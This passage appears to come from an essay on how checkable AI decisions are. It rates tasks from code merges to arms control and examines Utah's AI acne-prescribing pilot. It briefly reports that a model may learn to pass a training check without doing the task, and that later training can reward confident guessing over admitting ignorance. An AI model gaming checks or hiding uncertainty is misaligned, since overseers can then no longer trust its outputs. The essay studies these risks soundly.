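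Forecasts are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than research plans. Nobody can verify a forecast by reading it, but the outcome is eventually known, and developers can train and test models on thousands of questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not yet happened, so a model cannot have read the answers. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). Alexander's report shows that superforecasters no longer had a lead a year later.

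This result matters for the first premise because Kahneman and Klein thought world politics was among the hardest subjects to judge, yet machines have matched the best human forecasters there, at least on questions that close fairly soon. They did this without being able to check a forecast directly. Slow outcomes can provide enough feedback if somebody collects many of them. Nobody has done so for events 25 years ahead, so a model's success on shorter questions is only indirect evidence of how well it forecasts that far ahead.

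### Whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong

A user facing such uneven performance wants to know whether the system can handle her particular question. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can do, and the planks between them sag more over longer gaps. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap beneath her is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres.

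In the mathematical version, a task is a distance a from the nearest known task on one side and b from the nearest on the other, and the expected squared error is ab / (a + b). The error is 0.5 in the middle of a short gap, where a and b are both 1, and 2 in the middle of a long gap, where both are 4. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every gap and every error, but the walker would still spend 80% of her time over the longer gaps.

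The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres comes from how the engineer takes the average. If she sampled points along the bridge in proportion to where people walk, she would also get 6.8. Developers can reduce the same problem by testing a model on the mix of questions its users ask. But a user cannot learn from a correct average whether her own question falls in a short gap or a long one. She could learn this from the confidence a well-calibrated model attaches to each answer, and Gans shows that such calibration can make a system worth using when it would be too risky to use blindly. The user would rely on the confident answers and find another source for the rest.

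The first stage of training encourages calibration. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose "heads" and "tails" follow "The coin came up" equally often in the training text. A model that gives each word 50% has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that gives "heads" 90% and "tails" 10% averages 1.20. The penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of words in the text, which may differ from the frequencies of events in the world.

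Later training can undo this. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for admitting that it doesn't know. If it has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, so the training favours guessing over admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead lost it three points, answering would raise its average score only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

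OpenAI reported such a change in GPT-4 in 2023. After the first stage of training, the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after the later stages. This result covers one old model and one type of question. The more recent forecasting results are encouraging because Brier scores penalise poor calibration. A system that equals the best human forecasters' scores could be badly calibrated on those questions only if it were much better than they are at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

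But good calibration on forecasts may not extend to other work. When Chandra and colleagues turned off web search, Astra failed four problems and wrongly called two of them impossible, so a physicist who asked about those two would have received a confident wrong answer. As with people, a user can rely on a model's stated confidence only for the kinds of questions where someone has checked that confidence against the results.

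### What decides whether an AI system is skilled, and what decides whether anyone can know

An AI system can become skilled at a task if the cues it receives are regularly tied to outcomes, if it has learned from good feedback on such cases (its own or other people's), and if those cases resemble the ones it will judge. These conditions can hold whether or not an outsider can see the results. Whether an outsider can tell that the system is skilled depends on other things, such as how many independent outcomes are on record, whether the baseline is fair, and whether the outsider can inspect the answers directly.

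In people, learning a skill from feedback and showing others that the skill exists are largely separate matters. They overlap more in AI because a computer handles the rewards used in training, and a developer who can reward correct answers automatically can usually count them too. This helps explain why the most impressive results are in mathematics, programming and calculation, and it also makes those results easier to notice. A model could be just as good at giving marriage advice without anyone being able to show it.

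The overlap has limits. Training on human text may have given a model abilities that no developer has thought to measure. A check used in training is also poor evidence of ability afterwards, because the model may have learned to satisfy it without doing the task, like the program with three stored lists.

Kahneman and Klein's test of the learning environment therefore matters most for AI when a system has no track record and nobody can inspect its answer. If a proof passes a reliable check, people can accept it without knowing how the system learned. A long, fair record on one type of decision is evidence that the system is skilled at similar decisions, and that those decisions are regular enough for skill to exist. When there is neither a record nor an answer to inspect, an environment without regularity or usable feedback is a good reason to distrust the system. A favourable environment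 is a weaker reason to trust it, because it shows only that the system could have become skilled.

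## Turning the criteria into a rating of decisions for AI

Before a bank lets an AI system approve loans, it needs to know whether it would notice if the system did the job badly. Researchers have published several schemes for deciding which tasks to hand over to AI, and a few include a version of this question. Most measure other things, such as what people would like to delegate or what AI systems can do.

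### Existing schemes

In an early attempt, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) surveyed Americans online about how much help they would want from AI with 100 tasks, from none to full automation. About five people rated each task in each of the survey's two versions. On average, they did not want full automation for any of the tasks. People were more willing to delegate when they trusted the AI agent, but their answers about risk had no significant link with their preferences. One question was about whether somebody should be accountable for a mistake, but none was about whether anybody would notice one. The answers are a poor guide to which tasks AI would do well, because the survey measured preferences and few respondents in 2019 can have used an AI agent capable of such work.

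*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) comes closer to checkability, or how readily an outsider can find out whether a decision was right. Wei describes some answers that are easier to check than to find, and others that are much easier to propose than to check. For example, anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it was good for people. Wei argues that developers can train AI more easily on a task if people agree about what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the answer, and it ranks answers from better to worse.

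Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But as Wei says, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare them with. METR's finding that models did worse on some hard-to-score work is better evidence. The five properties also describe what a developer needs for training, which can differ from what a user needs. For example, a developer can quickly check a maths answer against an answer key, which a user usually doesn't have.

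The largest recent scheme is the Agent Delegability Index, from *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026). Two of Anthropic's models rated 18,796 descriptions of work tasks from O\*NET, an American database of occupations, on four levels from no useful role for an AI agent to full delegation. By their ratings, agents could do at least a substantial part of the tasks that fill 35.2% of the world's working time, but could fully take over tasks that fill only 2.5% of it. The models also recorded four barriers to delegation: a need for physical presence, legal accountability, a need for personal trust, and lack of access to systems or places. A task might have none of these barriers even if nobody could tell good work on it from bad.

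To test the index, the researchers compared the two models' combined rating with a blind human rating of 300 tasks. The ratings matched exactly in 71% of cases. This is fairly good agreement, but it shows only that people and models make similar guesses about what agents can do, because no agent had to do the tasks. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) instead compares O\*NET's tasks with instructions for agents that people have shared on GitHub, a site for publishing code. This is evidence of what people actually try to automate, which may include plenty of work that they never check.

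A Google DeepMind framework does include checkability. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list eleven characteristics of a task that matter for delegation. One is verifiability, which they define as the difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. Others include how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone could undo it. The paper argues that one can delegate easily checked tasks without trusting the agent, but that other tasks require either a trusted agent or expensive oversight. The framework is a proposal. *AESP* (2026), which designs a payment protocol for AI agents, describes it as conceptual and notes that it leaves implementation for later work.

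*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) turns the cost of checking into a formula:

cost of checking = expert's wage × delay before the truth is known / expert's experience

Doubling the delay doubles the cost, because somebody is responsible for an undetected error for twice as long. In this model, a task is safe to hand over only if both AI can do it for less than a person's wage and an expert can check it within the budget.

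The formula's weak point is how it treats experience. In the model, a very experienced person can guess how a slow decision will turn out without waiting for the result. But when outcomes take ten years, experts have had few chances to learn from them, and years of work may not have made them better at guessing. The formula therefore probably underestimates how hard it is to check the slowest decisions. It also leaves out the problem of the hiring manager in the earlier examples, who got his results on time but never saw how the rejected applicants would have done.

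The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues against simply dividing tasks into easy and hard to check, which it compares to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter adds that tasks that are hard to check only because checking is expensive will probably be automated much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. The distinction matters in practice because extra money can pay for more checks of a legal contract, while the outcome of a treaty will not arrive any sooner.

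### Seven questions and six decisions

The criteria for judging human experts suggest a more detailed rating, with a separate question for each way that checking can fail. The version here is an illustration that nobody has tested, and its cut-offs and scores are matters of judgment.

| Question | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has any method beaten the base rate here? | Repeatedly, on new cases | Sometimes, or on a closely related task | No, or nobody has tried |
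| 2. How soon is the outcome known? | Within a month | Within a year | Later or never |
| 3. Is it known for every case, including rejected options? | For nearly all of them | Only for the options chosen | Often not even for those |
| 4. Does the decision change the outcome it is judged by? | Hardly at all | To some extent | So much that a bad decision could look good |
| 5. How many comparable cases arise each year? | More than 1,000 | 50 to 1,000 | Fewer than 50 |
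| 6. Do the test cases resemble those to be delegated? | Closely | In part | No, or there are none |
| 7. Can the output be inspected directly, and at what cost? | Yes, for much less than the cost of the work | Inspection catches many serious errors | Inspection catches few |

The six decisions in the next table range from routine ones to some of the most important a government makes.

| | Merging a tested code change | Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Approving a small loan | Prescribing acne treatment from a short list | Hiring a manager | Choosing an arms-control policy |
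|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Base rate beaten | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Speed of outcome | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Every case known | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Outcome unaffected | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Number of cases | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Test cases similar | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Direct inspection | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum (out of 14) | 13 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
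| Weakest of all seven | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest of 1 to 6, or inspection if higher | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A software team can run its tests in minutes on every proposed change, including the ones it turns down. The code change loses a point only because the tests may not cover everything that users will do with the program. The rain forecast has full marks except for inspection, since nobody can tell by reading a forecast whether it will rain. (The score for the number of cases assumes a national service that covers many towns.)

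Lenders' formulas predict default slightly better than the base rate does, and small loans that default usually do so within months. But the lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and the interest it charges can itself cause borrowers to default. Past borrowers may also be a poor guide to future ones if a recession starts.

The acne prescription gets only one point on the first question because an AI system that chooses among several creams has to do better than the simpler policy of giving everyone the most common one. Trials can show that a cream works better than no treatment, but that is no evidence that the system's choices beat this policy.

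Hiring a manager gets a point there because Kahneman and Klein list job turnover among the outcomes that formulas predicted much better than human judges did. Turnover is only loosely related to how well a manager will work. Arms control gets its single point because the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's long-range study beat the base rate at predicting which countries would become declared nuclear powers. But nobody has shown that anyone can reliably pick the policy that would stop a country from becoming one.

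### Adding the scores or taking the weakest answer

Some published measures add up scores on several factors. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one from 2018 in which online workers rated 2,069 work activities on 23 equally weighted factors, such as how routine an activity was and how much data it produced. A good score on one factor could therefore offset a bad score on another. In other measures, a single answer can decide the rating. In one used in *The atomic structure of work* (2026), four language models rate what AI can technically do, but a high enough business risk rules out automation however capable the AI is.

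The typhoid physician shows how adding up the scores can produce the wrong rating. He seemed to beat the base rate (2 points), learned within a month who had fallen ill (2), saw what happened to every patient on the ward (2), had perhaps a few hundred patients a year (1), and later judged patients just like those he had learned from (2). Inspecting his predictions would have revealed nothing (0), and he gets 0 on the fourth question because he was causing the disease. His total of 9 is higher than the small loan's 8, even though his record was worthless as evidence of skill. Using his lowest score as the rating would give him 0 instead.

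The main argument for rating a decision by its weakest answer is that several conditions are each necessary, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. A thousand more patients would not have made the physician's record more informative. The argument applies most strongly to the fourth and sixth questions, which concern whether the record measures the right thing.

The other conditions are less absolute. A large number of cases can partly make up for a small advantage over the base rate, because it lets an outsider detect the advantage. Delay is tolerable if somebody kept good records long ago, as with the forester's oaks. A lender doesn't need outcomes for the applicants it rejects if it only wants to know how well it chooses among people it would approve anyway. A 0 can therefore fairly be read to mean that somebody must solve that problem, or show that it doesn't matter in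 this case, before relying on the record.

Direct inspection does not fit into this scheme at all. If it counted as a seventh necessary condition, the rain forecast would score 0 despite the forecasters' excellent record. Inspection is an alternative to a record, so the score in the table's last row is:

checkability = the higher of (the lowest score on questions 1 to 6) and (the score on question 7)

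This gives the rain forecast a 2 because of its record and the code change a 2 because of inspection. It also shows which question to work on. For example, washing his hands would help the typhoid physician, but shortening the delay would not.

The formula treats inspection as sufficient, so a rater must be strict about what inspection reveals. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) calls a check "cheap" if it takes less effort than solving the problem, and gives the example of clicking a link a model supplied. The click shows whether the page exists, but the user must read the page to learn whether it supports the model's claim. Code can likewise pass all its tests and still contain a security flaw. A flaw is usually easy to confirm once found, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the code is secure.

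Letting AI do the inspecting also has limits. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist on which models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT confirm that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent, the main idea is new and the writing is readable. A model can assess readability from the document alone, but the accuracy of the facts depends on the world outside the document. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns of false confidence when an AI system audits another that shares its blind spots.

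### What reviewers can see in Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the system, from the company Nolla Health, can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physician oversight loosens in three stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and from then on check a weekly sample.

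The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is a twelve-month agreement with the company and states that it is not an endorsement. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. It must also submit reports and carry out statistical validation, and may share records with state-vetted auditors for these purposes.

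Physicians who review an AI system's prescription can see whether the treatment suits what the patient reported and whether they would have chosen it themselves. This direct inspection can catch dangerous errors, such as a drug the patient has said she is allergic to. But it mostly measures agreement between the system and the reviewer. If physicians tend to prescribe a cream that is slightly worse than another on the list, a system that does the same will pass review.

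The reviewer cannot see whether the patient's skin will improve, because improvement usually takes weeks. Even a photograph three months later would not show how the patient would have done with another cream or with none. If the system turns some people away, the prescriptions alone do not show whether it was right to do so. To answer these questions, somebody would have to follow patients up and compare them with a suitable group. The duty of statistical validation could include this work, but counting how often physicians agree would not be enough.

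Hogarth's comparison of settings helps to explain a further problem with the first stage, which is that the patients' results reflect the work of the system and the physicians together. Suppose the system would give four of the first 100 patients a bad prescription, and the physicians catch three of these errors. The results will look excellent, because only one patient gets a bad prescription. If the system then worked alone, the rate of bad prescriptions would rise from 1% to 4%. The figure to watch in the first stage is therefore how often the physicians had to change a prescription.

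The physicians may also miss more than they would working alone. Kahneman and Klein think that people should always supervise algorithms that replace human judgment, but they cite evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A simple precaution would be to have the physician write her own prescription for some patients before seeing the system's choice.

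The stages Bruce describes depend on how many patients the system has treated. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a bad prescription would still be compatible with an error rate as high as about 3%, and 500 with about 0.6%. That may well be acceptable for a skin cream. In the last stage, a small sample could take a while to reveal a problem. If 1% of prescriptions were bad and a physician checked 20 a week, she would find nothing wrong in about four weeks out of five. Over six months, she could expect to find about five bad prescriptions.

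*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, ties oversight to performance. A team records an agent's error rate, the time spent reviewing its work and how often reviewers accept bad work, then uses these figures to increase or reduce the agent's autonomy. *HAIF* stresses that reducing autonomy should be routine, because organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more.

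Utah already had a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says the pilot covers 192 drugs and that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. The difference matters because a system that is reliable with blood pressure pills might still make mistakes with antidepressants, and 250 patients spread evenly over 192 drugs would be only one or two per drug.

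The state will judge the renewal pilot by more than physicians' agreement. According to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*, the criteria include whether patients get refills on time and keep taking their medicine, as well as patient satisfaction, safety, and cost. Some of these are real outcomes. Satisfaction is the weakest of them, because shoppers in the experiment with hindsight ratings were also satisfied until they learned what they had bought.

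### Would raters agree, and would they be right?

A rating is of little use if two careful people score the same decision differently. In the survey by Lubars and Tan, agreement was very low. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, it was 0.063 when people imagined doing a task themselves and 0.174 when they imagined asking somebody else to do it. Respondents disagreed especially about automating house cleaning and breaking up with a partner. But the survey asked about preferences, on which people can reasonably differ. Questions about how many loans a bank makes, or when it learns of a default, should produce more agreement because they have factual answers.

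Raters can agree about the order of tasks and still disagree about which ones pass a fixed threshold. In the Agent Delegability Index, two models agreed fairly well about which tasks were more delegable than others (0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect), but one gave much higher ratings. By its ratings alone, 51% of the world's working time would be at least partly delegable, compared with 35% by the other's. Background instructions also affected the ratings. In a small trial, the average rose from 1.33 to 1.64, on a scale from 0 to 3, when the instructions described the model as a coding agent with tools.

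Using the weakest answer as the score makes such disagreements more serious. Suppose a decision deserves 2 on each of the first six questions, and a rater has a 10% chance of marking each one too low. The rater will get all six right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), so nearly half of such decisions would score too low. If three raters worked independently and the middle score counted for each question, the figure would rise from 53% to about 84%. Adding the answers is less sensitive to mistakes, since one mistake changes a total of 14 by only a point or two. But this is partly because adding gives little weight to any single low answer, even one that correctly identifies a fatal flaw.

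A more fundamental objection is that nobody may know in advance how regular an environment is. Kahneman and Klein admit that this is not always easy to determine, and that the result of Tetlock's study of experts was not obvious when he began. The first question avoids circular reasoning by requiring evidence that some method has beaten the base rate. But a score of 0 can mean either that many people have tried and failed, as with picking stocks from public information, or that nobody has tried. A rater should record which. Someone relying on Kahneman and Klein to rate political forecasting in 2009 would have given it 0, and the Good Judgment Project would have made that score wrong within a few years.

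For a new AI system, a low score on the first question is a reason to run a test, but low scores on the next three mean that an ordinary test would be slow or misleading. A system may be able to find cues that no person or formula has used, but nobody can tell whether it has without seeing the outcomes.

### Stakes, and decisions that score nothing

The rating does not measure how much harm a mistake would do, so a change to the software of a hobby website and a change to the software of an insulin pump could get the same score. Tomašev and colleagues treat the severity of a failure as separate from verifiability, whereas Gans combines the two in a single number, q, which is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to catch. In his model, the value of using an AI system instead of the user's alternative is 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error. In his bridge example, a walker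 who cannot see the gaps faces an expected squared error of about 1.13. Using the system is then worth 0.43 if q is 2, but −0.13 if q is 1.

Combining the quality of checking and the seriousness of mistakes into one value, q, is convenient for deciding whether to use a system, but it makes it harder to see what to do when q is low. If checking is poor, a company can pay for better checks. If one mistake could kill somebody, it may need to keep a person in charge or prevent the system from acting alone. Keeping the two criteria separate also makes it clearer how they interact. The harm from slow outcomes can range from tolerable to ruinous, depending on how serious and frequent mistakes are. Suppose a lender's AI system approves 200 loans a week, and a fault causes two extra defaults a week at $800 each. The lender will lose $1,600 if it discovers the fault after a week, and $64,000 if it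 takes 40 weeks.

It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of how far students trust an AI agent, included tasks chosen to differ in this respect. The agent planned a two-day schedule, which a student could change afterwards, and sent an email to a professor, which nobody could recall. The email is easy to inspect, but inspecting it helps only before the agent sends it. For reversible decisions, checking a sample afterwards may be enough.

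Hiring a manager and choosing an arms-control policy both score 0, so critics could fairly object that the rating excludes the decisions that matter most. An organisation that followed it mechanically might delegate thousands of small decisions to AI and never consider whether AI could help with the few large ones.

However, a score of 0 describes the decision, whoever makes it, so it is not evidence that people would decide better than AI. If nobody can tell whether a committee picks good managers, there is no better evidence for the committee's judgment than for the AI's. The choice between them then has to depend on other things, such as who can be held responsible, who can explain the reasons to those affected, and whether 500 firms using the same model would all make the same mistake. These are often good reasons to leave the decision with people.

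A large decision also usually contains smaller ones that are easier to check. A firm that would not let AI choose its manager could still have it confirm candidates' qualifications, and a foreign ministry could have it look for contradictions in a draft treaty. But these parts may be the least important, since checking a candidate's degree does not show whether they would lead a team well.

### Making a decision easier to check

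The scores also depend on how an organisation works, so it can often raise them. Wei points out that preparation can make answers much easier to check. Writing a good set of tests for a program takes time, but a computer can then check any number of attempts against it. Similarly, if a firm agrees on what a good answer to a hiring exercise looks like before the candidates arrive, the assessors can score each answer quickly and will disagree less.

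Following up rejected cases costs more, but a sample is enough. Suppose a lender turns down 3,000 applicants a year, and it picks 150 of them at random and lends each the usual amount. If 20% of them defaulted, at $800 a default, it would lose $24,000 before counting the interest from those who repaid. It would then know that the default rate among all the applicants it rejects is probably between 14% and 26%. If that is lower than its system predicted, the system has been turning away good customers. The sample must be random, because if a loan officer picked the most promising applicants, the lender still wouldn't know how the rest would have done.

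This would raise the lender's score on the third question from 1 to 2, and probably on the sixth too, because the system could then learn from people like those it rejects. The overall score would remain 1 because of the delay and the effect of interest rates. The lender could reduce the delay by tracking missed first payments, but only after checking in old records that they predict default. An organisation that wants a better score may be tempted to switch to whatever outcome arrives soonest. For example, a firm that judged its managers by sales in their first three months would get quick, plentiful results, but might learn to hire managers who exhaust their staff.

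A randomised trial can test decisions that affect their own outcomes. In Utah, researchers could randomly assign willing patients to the AI system or a physician, and a dermatologist who did not know who had treated each patient could compare photographs of their skin three months later. If about 70% of patients improve either way, a trial with 260 patients in each group could probably rule out a success rate for the system ten percentage points below the physicians', using the same 5% test and 80% power as before. Ruling out a gap of five points would take about 1,040 patients in each group. A third group, in which everyone got the most common cream, would show whether choosing a treatment for each patient helps.

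Nobody can assign arms-control treaties at random, but officials can record what they expect. Before choosing between two policies, they could write down the probability that, under each one, the other country will admit inspectors within a year or test a new missile within three years. An AI system could do the same. They could check only the predictions for the policy they chose. Over dozens of such choices, though, the record would show whose predictions deserved attention, and a minister would no longer have to rely on whoever sounded most certain. She would still have to decide how much risk of war to accept in return for fewer missiles, and no later event could show that she had weighed them correctly.
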